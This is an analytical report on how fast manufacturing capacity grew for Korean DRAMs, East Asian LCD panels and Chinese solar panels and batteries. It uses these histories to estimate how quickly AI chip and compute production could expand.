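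Hyundai had a harder time because it had no electronics business when it entered in 1983. It first chose SRAM, a faster and more complicated type of memory, to avoid competing with Japanese firms, but faulty designs kept its yields low. In 1985 it switched to DRAMs, using designs licensed from a small American company, Vitelic, and got yields below 30% on its 256K chips. Hyundai improved its methods by making 256K chips for Texas Instruments from 1986. Goldstar, now LG, decided only in 1989 to enter the DRAM market, and relied on technology from Hitachi. By 1994 the two firms ranked sixth and seventh in the world in DRAMs.

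Samsung got a chip to market in less than two years but took much longer to cover the cost. Just after it started selling 64K DRAMs, their price fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 in mid-1985. Samsung's investment needs in 1984 and 1985 were three times its semiconductor revenue, and by the end of 1986 it had lost about 200 billion won ($250 million) on chips. Hyundai's revenue was a tenth of its investment in 1986 and half of it in 1987, and first exceeded it in 1988.

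Samsung and Hyundai survived because they belonged to chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates that dominate Korean industry. Samsung's telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses paid for its chip factories, and Hyundai's chairman had accepted in advance that the chip business might lose money for five years. An independent start-up with the same technology and losses would probably have failed. The state had helped create the chaebol with cheap loans in the 1970s, but Kim finds that it gave chipmakers little direct help until Samsung had succeeded. Kim also credits the US–Japan agreement for the market recovery that let Korean firms break through in 1987.

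Samsung's share of the memory market doubled each year from 1986 to 1988, from 1.4% to 5.6%, then grew only 13% a year until 1993. The earlier rate was high largely because Samsung started with a small share.

### Growth in bits and growth in factories

Korean firms made twice as many bits of DRAM in the first nine months of 1992 as in the same months of 1991. The sources of the increase can be calculated from the USITC's figures.

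| Korean DRAM production | Jan–Sep 1991 | Jan–Sep 1992 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (thousand wafers) | 1,616 | 1,591 | 0.98x |
| Utilisation | 81.9% | 94.5% | 1.15x |
| Wafer starts (thousand) | 1,323 | 1,504 | 1.14x |
| Working chips per wafer | 246 | 199 | 0.81x |
| Bits per chip (million) | 0.95 | 2.09 | 2.20x |
| Bits made (trillion) | 308 | 624 | 2.03x |

Wafer starts are capacity times utilisation, so growth in bits is the product of four multipliers:

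0.985 (capacity) × 1.154 (utilisation) × 0.81 (chips per wafer) × 2.20 (bits per chip) = 2.03

Bit output doubled although the factories did not grow. Firms ran them harder, which gave 14% more wafers, and the rest of the increase came from denser chips. Assuming every chip of 1M or larger was either a 1M or a 4M, the 4M share of these chips rose from about 9% to 39%. Each wafer yielded fewer working chips, probably because 4M chips were physically larger and firms were still learning to make them. Treating the doubling in bits as a doubling in factories would overestimate growth in wafer starts about sevenfold (100% instead of 14%).

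The USITC counted Korean firms' wafers without adjusting for size, though they ranged from four to six inches across. If firms were replacing small wafers with larger ones, the silicon area they processed grew faster than the 1.14x growth in wafer count.

Converting production lines from older, smaller chips made the growth in newer chips look fast as well. Korean capacity for DRAMs of 1M and above rose 1.54x in 1991, from 1.21 million to 1.87 million wafers a year, while total DRAM capacity rose only 1.14x. Firms also made other kinds of memory and logic chips on the same equipment, and could shift capacity between these and DRAMs.

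American fabs also increased output without expanding their workforce. Their output per labour hour rose from 14.1 million bits in 1989 to 35.4 million in 1991. Total hours fell by about 3%, so total output rose about 2.4x in two years. The firms' DRAM revenue still fell from $1.59 billion to $1.03 billion over the same period.

### Learning and yields

Fabs also produce more as engineers learn to use them. As much as 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and experience can bring the failure rate below 10%. Irwin and Klenow cite a simulation in which Japanese and American makers of 16K DRAMs both started in 1978 with yields of about 2%. By 1982 yields had reached 39% in Japan and 26% in the United States. If the simulation is right, a Japanese wafer gave almost 20 times as many working chips in 1982 as in 1978, with no new factories.

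To measure the speed of learning, Irwin and Klenow used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 merchant firms and seven DRAM generations from 1974 to 1992, collected by the market research firm Dataquest. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices. In their model, a firm with a large market share can charge more above its cost:

cost = price × (1 + s/η)

where s is the firm's market share and η is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. They took η as −1.8, so a firm with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 90% of the price. This cost allows for the fact that making a chip today also makes later chips cheaper. They then assumed that cost falls with experience E:

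cost = constant × E^β, with learning rate = 1 − 2^β

A β of −0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, meaning that cost falls by 20% each time experience doubles. Their estimates average about 20%. An older figure of 28%, which the US Office of Technology Assessment repeated in 1983, came from a simple comparison of average prices and total output between 1964 and 1975.

In this model, a firm learns about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own, and it makes little difference whether the two firms are in the same country. Suppose a firm has made 100 million chips and the rest of the world 900 million. Counting others' chips at 0.3 each, the firm has the experience of making 370 million chips. If it doubles its own total, its cost falls by about 7%, but if the rest of the world doubles its total, the firm's cost falls by about 16%. Learning from other firms would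 help a latecomer such as Samsung. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread, and it may have spread through licences and joint ventures that firms paid for.

The 20% estimate assumes that firms were not short of capacity. Industry-wide utilisation of 43% to 78% between 1978 and 1992 supports this for most of the period, but DRAM makers did run short in 1988 and 1989, when high prices caused by the shortage would look like high costs. Experience with earlier generations also helped firms little with later ones, with a marginal effect in only two of the seven. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning did carry over between all generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip. He also found some sign that Japanese firms learned faster, which Irwin and Klenow did not.

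*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that learning takes deliberate work and that firms lose some knowledge when they move a new process from the site that developed it to another. A company that builds several fabs at once therefore has to relearn part of the process in each one, so new capacity at first produces fewer working chips than its wafer count suggests.

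### What applies to today's fabs

The Korean expansion was small by current standards. In 1990 the three firms together could process about 160,000 wafers a month. Even if all of these were six-inch wafers, they would have the same total area as only 40,000 modern 12-inch wafers, the monthly capacity of a single large fab. Korea took seven years to reach that capacity from almost nothing. Its growth rates in the 1980s are therefore weak evidence of how fast TSMC, which already runs many such fabs, can expand. Wafer capacity grew slowly after 1990, but prices were low and firms could get more bits from denser chips, so the slow growth does not reflect a physical limit.

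AI computing power can grow faster than fab capacity in the same way that Korean bit output did. Large gains from yield are less likely, because yields of AI processors are already far above the 2% at which 16K DRAMs started.

Samsung's 19 months from decision to sales would be very hard to match for leading-edge chips. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later, although it builds faster in Taiwan. Samsung also licensed an existing design for a product that other companies had sold for years. A firm that wants to make the newest AI processors cannot buy a proven 3-nanometre process in the same way.

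In the 1980s much of the growth came from new entrants. About ten firms made 64K DRAMs in Japan alone, and three Korean companies then entered the market. *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2008) found that the number of DRAM makers rose steeply through the early chip generations and fell sharply in later ones. Growth in high-bandwidth memory now has to come from three firms that are already large. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix (formerly Hyundai's chip business), were among the Korean entrants.

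The other major difference is equipment. Korean firms could buy machines from many competing American and Japanese suppliers. Leading-edge chipmakers today all have to share ASML's output of EUV machines.

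## Flat-panel display factories in Korea, Taiwan and China

In the mid-1990s the three Korean memory makers, Samsung, LG and Hyundai, also began making liquid-crystal displays (LCDs), the flat screens used in laptops, monitors and televisions. Taiwanese firms followed in the late 1990s, and Chinese firms on a large scale after 2009. Japan made over 95% of the world's thin-film-transistor LCDs, the main type, in 1996 and under 11% in 2005, according to Hart's *Flat Panel Displays*. Panel makers measure capacity in square metres of glass, so growth can be split into the part that came from larger sheets and the part that came from processing more sheets.

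### How a panel line works

An LCD is two sheets of glass with liquid crystal between them and a light behind. One sheet carries a grid of tiny transistors, one for each coloured dot on the screen, which control how much light each dot lets through. To make the transistors, a factory deposits thin films on the glass, prints a pattern on them by lithography, etches away the unwanted parts, and repeats these steps several times. It then seals the two sheets together, fills the gap with liquid crystal and cuts out the panels.

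Chip fabs use the same basic steps as panel factories and also need clean rooms, robots and teams of engineers to find faults. But the smallest features on a panel are micrometres wide, hundreds of times coarser than those on a leading-edge chip, so panel makers have never needed EUV machines.

Panel makers, like chipmakers, had trouble with yields. *Industry Creation and the New Geography of Innovation* (Murtha, Lenway and Hart, 2004) describes the start of DTI, a joint venture of IBM and Toshiba that opened one of the first large-screen lines in Japan in May 1991. A single microscopic particle could spoil a display, and that September only about 8% of DTI's displays worked. By April 1992 about 40% did, a fivefold gain in seven months from the same plant.

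### Glass generations

A "generation" is a range of glass sizes and the set of machines built to handle them. Most of the sizes here come from Murtha (2007), *Metanational Management in the TFT-LCD Industry*, and the dates are for early production lines.

| Generation | Typical sheet (mm) | Area (m²) | Production began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 × 400 | 0.12 | 1991 |
| 2 | 370 × 470 | 0.17 | 1994 |
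| 3 | 550 × 650 | 0.36 | 1995 |
| 4 | 680 × 880 | 0.60 | 2000 |
| 5 | 1,000 × 1,200 | 1.2 | 2002 |
| 6 | 1,500 × 1,800 | 2.7 | 2004 |
| 8 | 2,160 × 2,460 | 5.3 | 2006 |
| 10 | 2,880 × 3,130 | 9.0 | 2009 |

The area of the largest glass sheet grew 75-fold in 18 years, or 1.27x a year. Most machines process one sheet at a time, so a larger sheet gives more display area for roughly the same number of operations. Murtha cites an index from the toolmaker AKT in which equipment cost per square metre fell about 80% between Gen 4 and Gen 8.

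Two successive plants of LG.Philips LCD, a joint venture of LG and Philips that is now LG Display, show how much the larger glass contributed. The Gen 5 plant, P5, was due to process 60,000 sheets a month by the end of 2003 (*LG Philips LCD opens LCD fab*, Vision Systems Design). The Gen 6 plant, P6, was due to reach 90,000 by the third quarter of 2005 (*LG.Philips starts mass production at Korean TFT-LCD factory*, Semiconductor Digest, 2004).

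P5: 60,000 sheets × 1.375 m² = 82,500 m² a month

P6: 90,000 sheets × 2.775 m² = 250,000 m² a month

P6 had three times the capacity of P5 because it could process 1.5 times as many sheets, each with twice the area. If LG.Philips had built P6 for Gen 5 glass, the same 90,000 sheets would have given it only about 124,000 m².

### Three waves of expansion

The table gives capacity in millions of square metres of glass a year. Several figures are estimates built up from individual plants. Where the data allow, the last two columns split the annual multiplier into growth in the number of sheets and growth in their average size.

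| Case | Start | End | Years | Annual multiplier | More sheets | Larger sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: Samsung, LG and Hyundai | 0.23 (end 1995) | 0.75 (end 1998) | 3 | 1.47x | 1.26x | 1.17x |
| Korea: LG.Philips, Gen 5 and Gen 6 plants only | 0.86 (end 2002) | 4.9 (end 2005) | 3 | 1.78x | 1.52x | 1.17x |
| Taiwan: AUO | 0.27 (1999) | 4.4 (2006, shipments) | 7 | 1.49x | – | – |
| China: CSOT | 9.2 (2010) | 37 (2019) | 9 | 1.17x | 1.13x | 1.03x |
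| China: all makers | 73 (2016) | about 230 (2023) | 7 | 1.18x | – | – |
| World | 225 (2013) | 335 (2020) | 7 | 1.06x | – | – |

The first Korean row counts the lines for which Murtha and colleagues give dates, which are three Gen 2 lines by the end of 1995, then two Gen 3 lines and one slightly larger line by early 1998. The assumed rate for each line is 37,500 sheets a month, the rate of Sharp's Gen 1 line in early 1993, when it made 90,000 displays a month with four displays to a sheet and a 60% yield. A different figure would change the starting capacity but not the growth rate, as long as all the lines were equally busy. Korean firms kept building through the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, and Samsung doubled its capacity in 1999.

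The 1.78x for LG.Philips is too high as a rate for the whole company, because it leaves out the firm's older plants and so starts from too small a base. LG.Philips LCD told investors that it shipped 771,000 m² of displays in the last quarter of 2004, 42% more than a year earlier. According to market data in Widescreen Review (2006), its share of world display area was 20% in the second quarter of 2006, when the total was about 7.35 million m². Its shipments therefore grew about 1.5x a year from the last quarter of 2003 to the second quarter of 2006.

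Taiwan's largest panel maker, AUO, was formed in 2001 by the merger of Acer Display and Unipac, which had each started mass-producing large panels in 1999. The table assumes that they began with one Gen 3.5 line and one Gen 2 line, each running at Sharp's 37,500 sheets. If the true starting size was twice as large, growth falls from 1.49x to 1.35x a year, and if it was half as large, growth rises to 1.64x. The end figure is based on AUO's 15.1% share of world shipments in mid-2006, so its actual capacity was somewhat higher. Taiwanese firms together had 43.84% of the world market by 2004, close behind Korea's 45.96%, according to iSuppli figures in Tom's Hardware's *Korea and Taiwan battle for TFT-LCD domination*.

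China had 0.12% of the market that year, and Semenza writes in *The Display Industry* that it became a significant source of supply in 2011. The figures for CSOT, which along with BOE is one of the two largest Chinese makers, use the sheet counts and start dates in Wikipedia's *List of flat panel display manufacturers*. They assume that CSOT's first two lines run Gen 8.5 glass and that all its lines reached their listed capacity, though the newer ones may not have done so by 2019.

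TrendForce (2017) put world capacity for large panels at 246.6 million m² in 2017, up 1.3% from 2016, when China's share was 30.1%. Counterpoint Research's *China’s Share in Global Display Capacity to Reach 75% in 2028* gives China's share as 68% in 2023. The table applies that share to the world total for 2020, because world capacity was growing slowly by then. The two sources also cover slightly different sets of factories, so China's growth rate of 1.18x a year is approximate, but only a very large error would bring it near the early Korean and Taiwanese rates. Counterpoint expects China's capacity to grow by only 1.04x a year from 2023 to 2028.

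China's capacity grew at a slower rate, but the increase in glass area was far larger. The three lines that CSOT opened after its first one added about 28 million m² of annual capacity by 2019, more than a hundred times what the Korean firms had in 1995. Chinese firms grew mainly by building more lines, and larger glass sheets had almost stopped contributing to growth. Sharp opened its Gen 10 plant in 2009, and Semenza reports that no other firm had followed by 2012, because existing Gen 8 lines could make large televisions almost as efficiently.

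Panel makers built enough capacity to cause a glut. Display Daily put excess capacity at 13.6% in 2019, and television panel prices fell to record lows. Korean firms responded by planning to close factories with 57 million m² of capacity between 2019 and 2021. In 2020, LCD capacity was on course to fall for the first time that Display Daily knew of. World capacity growth of 1.06x a year therefore reflects closures and weak prices as well as construction.

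### How long the plants took

Samsung broke ground on a line for 600 × 720 mm glass in January 1997 and started it up in the first quarter of 1998, 12 to 14 months later. In Taiwan, AUO broke ground on its Gen 6 plant in July 2003 and aimed to complete it in the fourth quarter of 2004, 15 to 17 months later (AUO 2003). BOE began building the world's first Gen 10.5 plant, in Hefei, in December 2015 and started production there in December 2017. Plants took longer to reach full capacity. P6 started mass production in August 2004 and was not due to run at full rate until a year later.

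These times are short compared with the 31 months that new American aircraft plants needed to reach full production, although the panel plants were larger and more automated. Panel makers were repeating a job that they and their suppliers had done only two or three years earlier. Sharp ran short of experienced people when it tried to start a Gen 2.5 line and a Gen 3 line together in 1995, and it struggled with the Gen 3 line well into 1996. DTI moved its experienced engineers to a single Gen 3 line and had it at full yield by May.

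### Machines and know-how for newcomers

The Korean entrants bought equipment, process recipes and a lot of consulting from the firms that had already succeeded in Japan and from their suppliers. No one company sold a whole working factory, but a newcomer could buy almost everything it needed. After the yield problems of 1991, AKT, a venture of the American firm Applied Materials and Japan's Komatsu, developed a deposition machine for Toshiba and Sharp. AKT then sold the machines to any producer for about $5 million each, and a large Gen 2 fab needed about four. Suppliers like AKT saw how their machines behaved in many customers' factories, and Murtha thinks some of them may have known more about raising yields than the panel makers did.

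Taiwanese firms relied more on licences. In 1998 Acer Display signed a technology-transfer agreement with IBM, and Unipac signed one with Matsushita. Semenza explains that Japanese companies, short of money during a long slowdown, had cut investment and made technology and supply agreements with Taiwanese producers instead. Japanese firms got panels without paying for new fabs, and Taiwanese firms began production within about a year.

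Access to suppliers mattered more than public money in the early 1990s. The US government paid for American display research, but its programme favoured American equipment and did not give firms a high-volume line to test it on. American firms that bought mostly domestic equipment never reached mass production, but IBM did by manufacturing in Japan with Toshiba.

Timing also helped newcomers. Mathews (2005), in *Strategy and the crystal cycle*, counted four boom-and-bust cycles in the industry's short history and found that firms had successfully entered only during downturns. Suppliers and licence holders are keener to sell in a downturn, and a plant started then may open during a recovery. Japanese banks were short of capital when the Koreans entered, and Korean firms were short of it when the Taiwanese did. Many of the Chinese plants followed industry-wide losses in 2010 and 2011, and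 local governments put up much of the money.

### Was there an equivalent of ASML?

The panel industry never depended on one supplier as much as makers of leading-edge chips depend on ASML. Corning came closest, because its patented fusion process makes very thin, flawless glass without polishing, an advantage that grew as sheets got larger. But Asahi Glass and Nippon Electric Glass also sold glass for displays. AKT competed with Unaxis-Balzers and the Korean firm Jusung in deposition equipment in 2005, and both Canon and Nikon made lithography machines. DisplaySearch (2007) noted that only a few firms made glass, liquid crystals and optical films, which kept those businesses fairly profitable.

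Suppliers also invested early. Corning decided in early 1988 to build a display-glass plant in Japan, more than three years before the first large-screen lines opened. If it had waited for orders, the first fabs might not have had enough glass to learn the manufacturing process, because they wasted most of what they used.

### Panel factories as packaging plants

TSMC is now using old panel factories for chip packaging. Innolux, a Taiwanese panel maker, closed its Gen 5.5 line in Tainan at the end of 2023 because the line could no longer compete with larger ones. Taipei Times (2024) reported that TSMC bought the plant in August 2024 for NT$17.14 billion ($531 million). TSMC opened it as its AP8 packaging plant in April 2025, less than eight months later. Small-scale production was planned for the end of that year, about 16 months after the purchase, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up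 CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024).

This saves time because old panel factories have large clean rooms and ample power. The machines inside matter less, although *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs* (Kuo, 2026) reports that some panel makers are keeping their old lines and adapting them so they can package chips themselves. A factory still in use takes longer to convert. *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that workers at the two plants expect production to end only in April and September 2027, because AUO has to move the work and customers have to certify the replacement lines. The supply of old panel plants is also limited, and buying them doesn't relieve a shortage of EUV machines.

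### How far panels are a precedent for chips

Panel makers' capacity grew about 1.5x a year for as long as seven years, even though, like chipmakers, they depend on clean rooms and billion-dollar plants and struggle with yields. They started from small bases, which a single modern line now exceeds many times over, and they were helped by moving to larger glass. Chipmakers don't have that help, because fabs have stayed on 12-inch wafers since moving from 8-inch around the turn of the century. Growth in the number of sheets is therefore the better guide, and it was 1.26x a year in Korea in the late 1990s and 1.13x at CSOT. If leading-edge wafer capacity grew at those rates, performance per unit of silicon grew at Dean's 1.35x, and yield and AI's share of wafers stayed the same, AI computing power would grow 1.5x to 1.7x a year.

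Packaging could benefit from larger sheets, as displays did. TSMC is building a pilot line that replaces round wafers with square panels, at first 310 mm on a side, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026). Each panel has about 1.36 times the area of a 12-inch wafer but is still smaller than the glass in DTI's first factory, so there is plenty of room to grow. But the same report puts mass production in late 2028 or 2029.

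## Chinese solar panel and battery manufacturing

Display makers expanded capacity about 1.5x a year while their industry was small and 1.06x a year once it was large. Solar panel makers grew 1.5x a year at a much larger scale, from 219 gigawatts (GW) of annual capacity worldwide in 2019 to 1,103 GW in 2023, when more than four-fifths of it was in China. The expansion ended in a glut, and in 2025 the industry used less than half of its capacity.

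A solar panel, or module, starts as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chemical plants produce. Manufacturers melt it into ingots, saw the ingots into thin wafers, process each wafer into a cell that generates electricity, and seal the cells under glass. Each step has its own factories and capacity. Firms sell modules by the power they produce in full sun, so the industry measures capacity in gigawatts a year.

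### Capacity, output and installations

World figures for module capacity and output from 2004 to 2024 come from the International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme (IEA PVPS), whose *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025) includes Chinese factories only from 2006. The 2025 figures are from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA), as reported in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. Figures for China's output from 2007 to 2013 come from Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition*. The 2014 figure is 64% of world output, the share REN21 gives for China, and the later ones come from CPIA and IEA PVPS.

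| Year | World capacity (GW a year) | World output (GW) | Capacity used | China's output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 73% | – |
| 2005 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 61% | – |
| 2006 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 71% | – |
| 2007 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 52% | 1.3 |
| 2008 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 56% | 2.7 |
| 2009 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 55% | 5.0 |
| 2010 | 34.8 | 21.4 | 61% | 12.4 |
| 2011 | 52.0 | 36.6 | 70% | 22.8 |
| 2012 | 58.0 | 36.5 | 63% | 25.2 |
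| 2013 | 60.5 | 39.9 | 66% | 25.6 |
| 2014 | 67.3 | 46.0 | 68% | 29 |
| 2015 | 93.7 | 62.7 | 67% | – |
| 2016 | 104.9 | 78.1 | 74% | – |
| 2017 | 154.9 | 105.1 | 68% | – |
| 2018 | 183.8 | 116.0 | 63% | – |
| 2019 | 219.2 | 140.3 | 64% | – |
| 2020 | 326.7 | 179.5 | 55% | – |
| 2021 | 482.7 | 242.4 | 50% | – |
| 2022 | 716.6 | 378.6 | 53% | 295 |
| 2023 | 1,103 | 612.2 | 56% | 518 |
| 2024 | 1,405 | 725.9 | 52% | 627 |
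| 2025 | 1,430 | 693.6 | 48% | 575 |

World growth came in two bursts with a slow period between them.

| Period | Years | Capacity (GW a year) | Annual multiplier | Output (GW) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | 5 | 2.9 to 52 | 1.78x | 2.1 to 36.6 | 1.78x |
| 2011–2016 | 5 | 52 to 105 | 1.15x | 36.6 to 78.1 | 1.16x |
| 2016–2019 | 3 | 105 to 219 | 1.28x | 78.1 to 140 | 1.22x |
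| 2019–2023 | 4 | 219 to 1,103 | 1.50x | 140 to 612 | 1.45x |
| 2023–2025 | 2 | 1,103 to 1,430 | 1.14x | 612 to 694 | 1.06x |

World solar manufacturing capacity grew fastest in the three years from 2006 to 2009, at 1.9x a year from a base of 2.9 GW. The rapid growth after 2019 is a better guide to chip production because the industry was already large. In 2023, firms added 386 GW of capacity, more than the world's total in 2020. A standard panel of about 2.7 m² produces around 600 watts, so total capacity in 2023 was equal to some 5 billion m² of panels a year, about 15 times the area of display glass that the world could make in 2020.

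China's early growth was faster still. Chinese firms' cell output grew 3.1x a year from 0.04 GW in 2004 to 1.19 GW in 2007, according to the Earth Policy Institute. It then grew 2.1x a year to reach 24.3 GW in 2011. 2010 was the seventh year in a row in which China at least doubled its output (Roney 2011). These are the highest sustained rates in the solar record, but they started from a very small base. A single Chinese company now plans to re-equip 20 GW of cell lines, 500 times the country's output in 2004.

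Solar installations have followed module output, and both have stayed far below manufacturing capacity. In 2011 the world had the capacity to make 52 GW of modules, but it made 36.6 GW and installed 29.9 GW. In 2025 it had the capacity to make 1,430 GW, but it made 694 GW and installed about 698 GW, according to IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An estimate of 2025 panel demand based on factory capacity would have been about double the actual figure.

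Capacity estimates also differ between sources, which changes the growth rate. Enerdata, an energy data firm, puts world module capacity at 250 GW in 2021 and 1,315 GW in 2025, or growth of 1.51x a year. The series in the table gives 1.31x a year over the same period, mainly because its 2021 figure is almost twice as large. Output estimates differ too. TaiyangNews reported that China's statistics bureau counted 832.7 GW of cells from the country's larger manufacturers in 2025, while CPIA put the world total at 757 GW.

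Some of the disagreement may come from production lines that still exist but have few customers. The share of cells using a design called PERC fell from about 64% in 2023 to about 20% in 2024 because a more efficient design, TOPCon, replaced it. Capacity figures may still include PERC lines whose cells no longer sell. Part of the new capacity built in 2023 and 2024 therefore replaced older lines, so usable capacity grew more slowly than the totals suggest.

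### How Chinese firms expanded so quickly

Chinese firms entered the solar industry by buying production lines from European, American and Japanese equipment makers, who competed to sell them, and by hiring managers and engineers who had trained abroad. Much of the know-how came with the machines, as it had for the Korean and Taiwanese panel makers. At first nearly all their customers were foreign. In 2008 China made about 2.5 GW of cells but installed only 0.04 GW of panels. European feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for solar electricity, supported most of the world's demand.

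By 2012, Chinese equipment makers could supply every machine needed for a line making ordinary silicon cells, according to IEA PVPS's *China National Photovoltaic Status Report 2012* (2013). Their crystal-growing furnaces were better and cheaper than imported ones, had most of the domestic market, and had begun to sell elsewhere in Asia. Module plants still imported the automatic laser equipment that joins cells together, though few factories used it. The local supply of machines removed a possible bottleneck, since cell makers that wanted to add many lines did not have to wait for one foreign supplier.

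Many companies could expand at once. In 2012 China had 20 to 30 firms that could actually produce polysilicon, more than 60 making wafers, more than 60 making cells and more than 330 making modules. Newcomers needed less money and skill at each later step. Many cell and module makers were clustered in the provinces around Shanghai, near suppliers of glass, frames and machinery.

Chinese firms usually need about a year or less to build a cell or module plant. The national totals are consistent with this. IEA PVPS's survey of China (2025) reports that cell capacity there grew 84% in 2023, to 930 GW, so firms brought at least 420 GW into use in twelve months. Refitting existing lines is also quick. TCL Solar announced in mid-2026 that it would convert 20 GW of cell capacity and 25 GW of module capacity to a newer design by the end of March 2027.

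Larger wafers also raised output per line. Firms moved from square wafers 166 mm across to 182 mm and 210 mm ones, which have 1.2 and 1.6 times the area, so a machine that handles the same number of wafers an hour produces more watts of solar capacity. By 2023 the two larger sizes had 98% of the Chinese market.

Cells also got more efficient, but slowly. Mass-produced Chinese cells cut from single crystals averaged 18.3% efficiency in 2012, and TOPCon cells averaged 25.7% in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *China 2025 Country Update*. Efficiency therefore rose 1.4x in 13 years, or 1.03x a year, while world module output grew 1.25x a year. So almost all of the growth came from factories making a larger area of panels. AI chip designers get much larger yearly gains from the same area of silicon.

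### Polysilicon shortages

Polysilicon production was the hardest step to expand. A polysilicon plant is a large chemical works that uses a lot of electricity, costs much more than a module plant of the same output, and takes about two years to build. Module makers could therefore add capacity faster than polysilicon makers could.

Solar manufacturers ran short of polysilicon from 2004 to 2008, when the spot price rose above $400 a kilogram. They ran short again from early 2021 to the end of 2022, when the price roughly quadrupled to about $40. Many module plants were probably idle for lack of material, which would help explain why factories used only 52% to 56% of their capacity in 2007 and 2008 and 50% to 53% in 2021 and 2022.

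Solar production kept growing during the polysilicon shortages. World cell output grew 1.6x a year from 2004 to 2008, and module output grew 1.35x in 2021 and 1.56x in 2022. But the shortages slowed growth, and output grew 1.9x in 2010 and 1.6x in 2023, after polysilicon had become plentiful again.

Cell makers also needed less silicon for each watt, because they cut thinner wafers, wasted less in sawing and made more efficient cells. IEA PVPS reports that consumption fell from 5.6 grams per watt in 2015 to about 2 grams in 2024. The effect on supply is easy to calculate:

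gigawatts of cells = polysilicon used ÷ grams per watt

In 2024, plants made about 1.9 million tonnes of polysilicon for solar cells, enough for 950 GW at 2 grams per watt. At the 2015 rate of polysilicon use per watt, it would have been enough for only 340 GW, less than half the capacity of the modules made in 2024. Using less polysilicon per watt raised the capacity that each tonne could supply by 1.12x a year for nine years, and this gain did not require new plants.

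China built most of the new plants. In 2012 it made 71,000 tonnes and imported 82,700 tonnes, more than half of its supply. In 2024 it made 1.82 million tonnes, 93% of the world total. Its output grew 1.31x a year over those 12 years, slower than cells grew in either burst but for much longer.

High prices during the second shortage led firms to build too much polysilicon capacity. By the end of 2024, world capacity had reached 3.25 million tonnes, enough for more than 1,600 GW of cells, and the spot price had fallen to $4.42 a kilogram. Firms had announced enough further projects to reach 5 million tonnes in 2025. Polysilicon went from the scarcest input to the most oversupplied in about two years, roughly the time it takes to build a plant.

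### Two gluts

The first glut followed the burst of growth that ended in 2011. The average price of a Chinese module fell 87%, from 36 yuan per watt in 2007 to 4.5 yuan in 2012. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, estimates that module prices fall about 26.7% each time the total number of panels ever made doubles. Cumulative cell output rose 11-fold from 2007 to 2012, or about 3.5 doublings, which at that rate would have lowered prices by 66%. The rest of the fall probably came from cheaper polysilicon and from firms selling at a loss.

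More than 80% of Chinese polysilicon makers stopped production in 2012, according to a CPIA survey, and so did more than half of the small and medium-sized module makers. China exported 12.5% more cells that year than in 2011 but earned 44% less from them. World module capacity grew only 1.09x a year from 2011 to 2014. Factory utilization did not reach 74% until 2016, five years after the burst ended.

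The second glut is much larger. Module prices fell from $0.119 per watt at the start of 2024 to $0.078 in December, below the lowest production cost, which CPIA then put at about $0.095. pv magazine's *China deploys 277.57 GW of solar in 2024* (2025) reports that the main Chinese solar companies' profits fell 72% that year and their average wait for payment rose from 69 days to 180. Prices rose 9% in 2025, to $0.09 per watt, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*.

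Module output fell in 2025 for the first time since 2012, by 4.4% worldwide and 8.4% in China. Polysilicon makers cut output the most, and Chinese production in the first ten months was almost 30% lower than a year earlier. TaiyangNews' *China’s Solar PV Manufacturing Faces Demand, Pricing Reset In 2025* reports that this was the first fall in polysilicon output since 2013, and that wafer output fell for the first time since 2009. Daqo, a large polysilicon maker, lost $170.5 million on revenue of $665.4 million, according to pv magazine.

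Chinese firms began to close plants faster than they opened them, and the country's module capacity shrank by 5.8%, to 1,089 GW. The Chinese government had made it harder to add capacity and was pressing firms to stop selling below cost. World capacity still rose 3% because firms elsewhere kept building. Subtracting China from CPIA's world totals shows that capacity in the rest of the world grew 47%, to about 340 GW. Manufacturers used only 35% of it. Much of that construction was a response to tariffs and subsidies that favour local factories, so it is weak evidence of demand.

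The glut had not cleared by 2026. Early that year, the leading wafer makers ran at 45% to 46% of capacity, according to pv magazine, and TCL Solar expected to lose between 3.6 and 3.9 billion yuan in the first half. Chinese solar exports doubled in March to 68 GW. Enerdata attributes the jump to the blockage of the Strait of Hormuz, which made fossil fuels harder to get, but buyers also had reason to order before China's tax rebate on exported panels was due to end on 1 April. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* forecasts that global installations will fall 8% in 2026, the first decline in more than 20 years.

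### Batteries

Some panel makers have reacted to the glut by moving into energy storage, where demand was still growing fast. A lithium-ion cell plant coats rolls of metal foil with active material, cuts the foil and winds or stacks it, then adds a liquid electrolyte and charges the cell for the first time. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells and most of the machines that produce them, as it does in solar.

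Electric vehicles use most lithium-ion cells. The total capacity of batteries in new vehicles worldwide grew from roughly 150 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2020 to 900 GWh in 2024, or about 1.6x a year. These figures count only batteries put to use, and factories could have made far more. Solar output grew at a similar rate from 2019 to 2023, and both industries were already large at the start of these periods.

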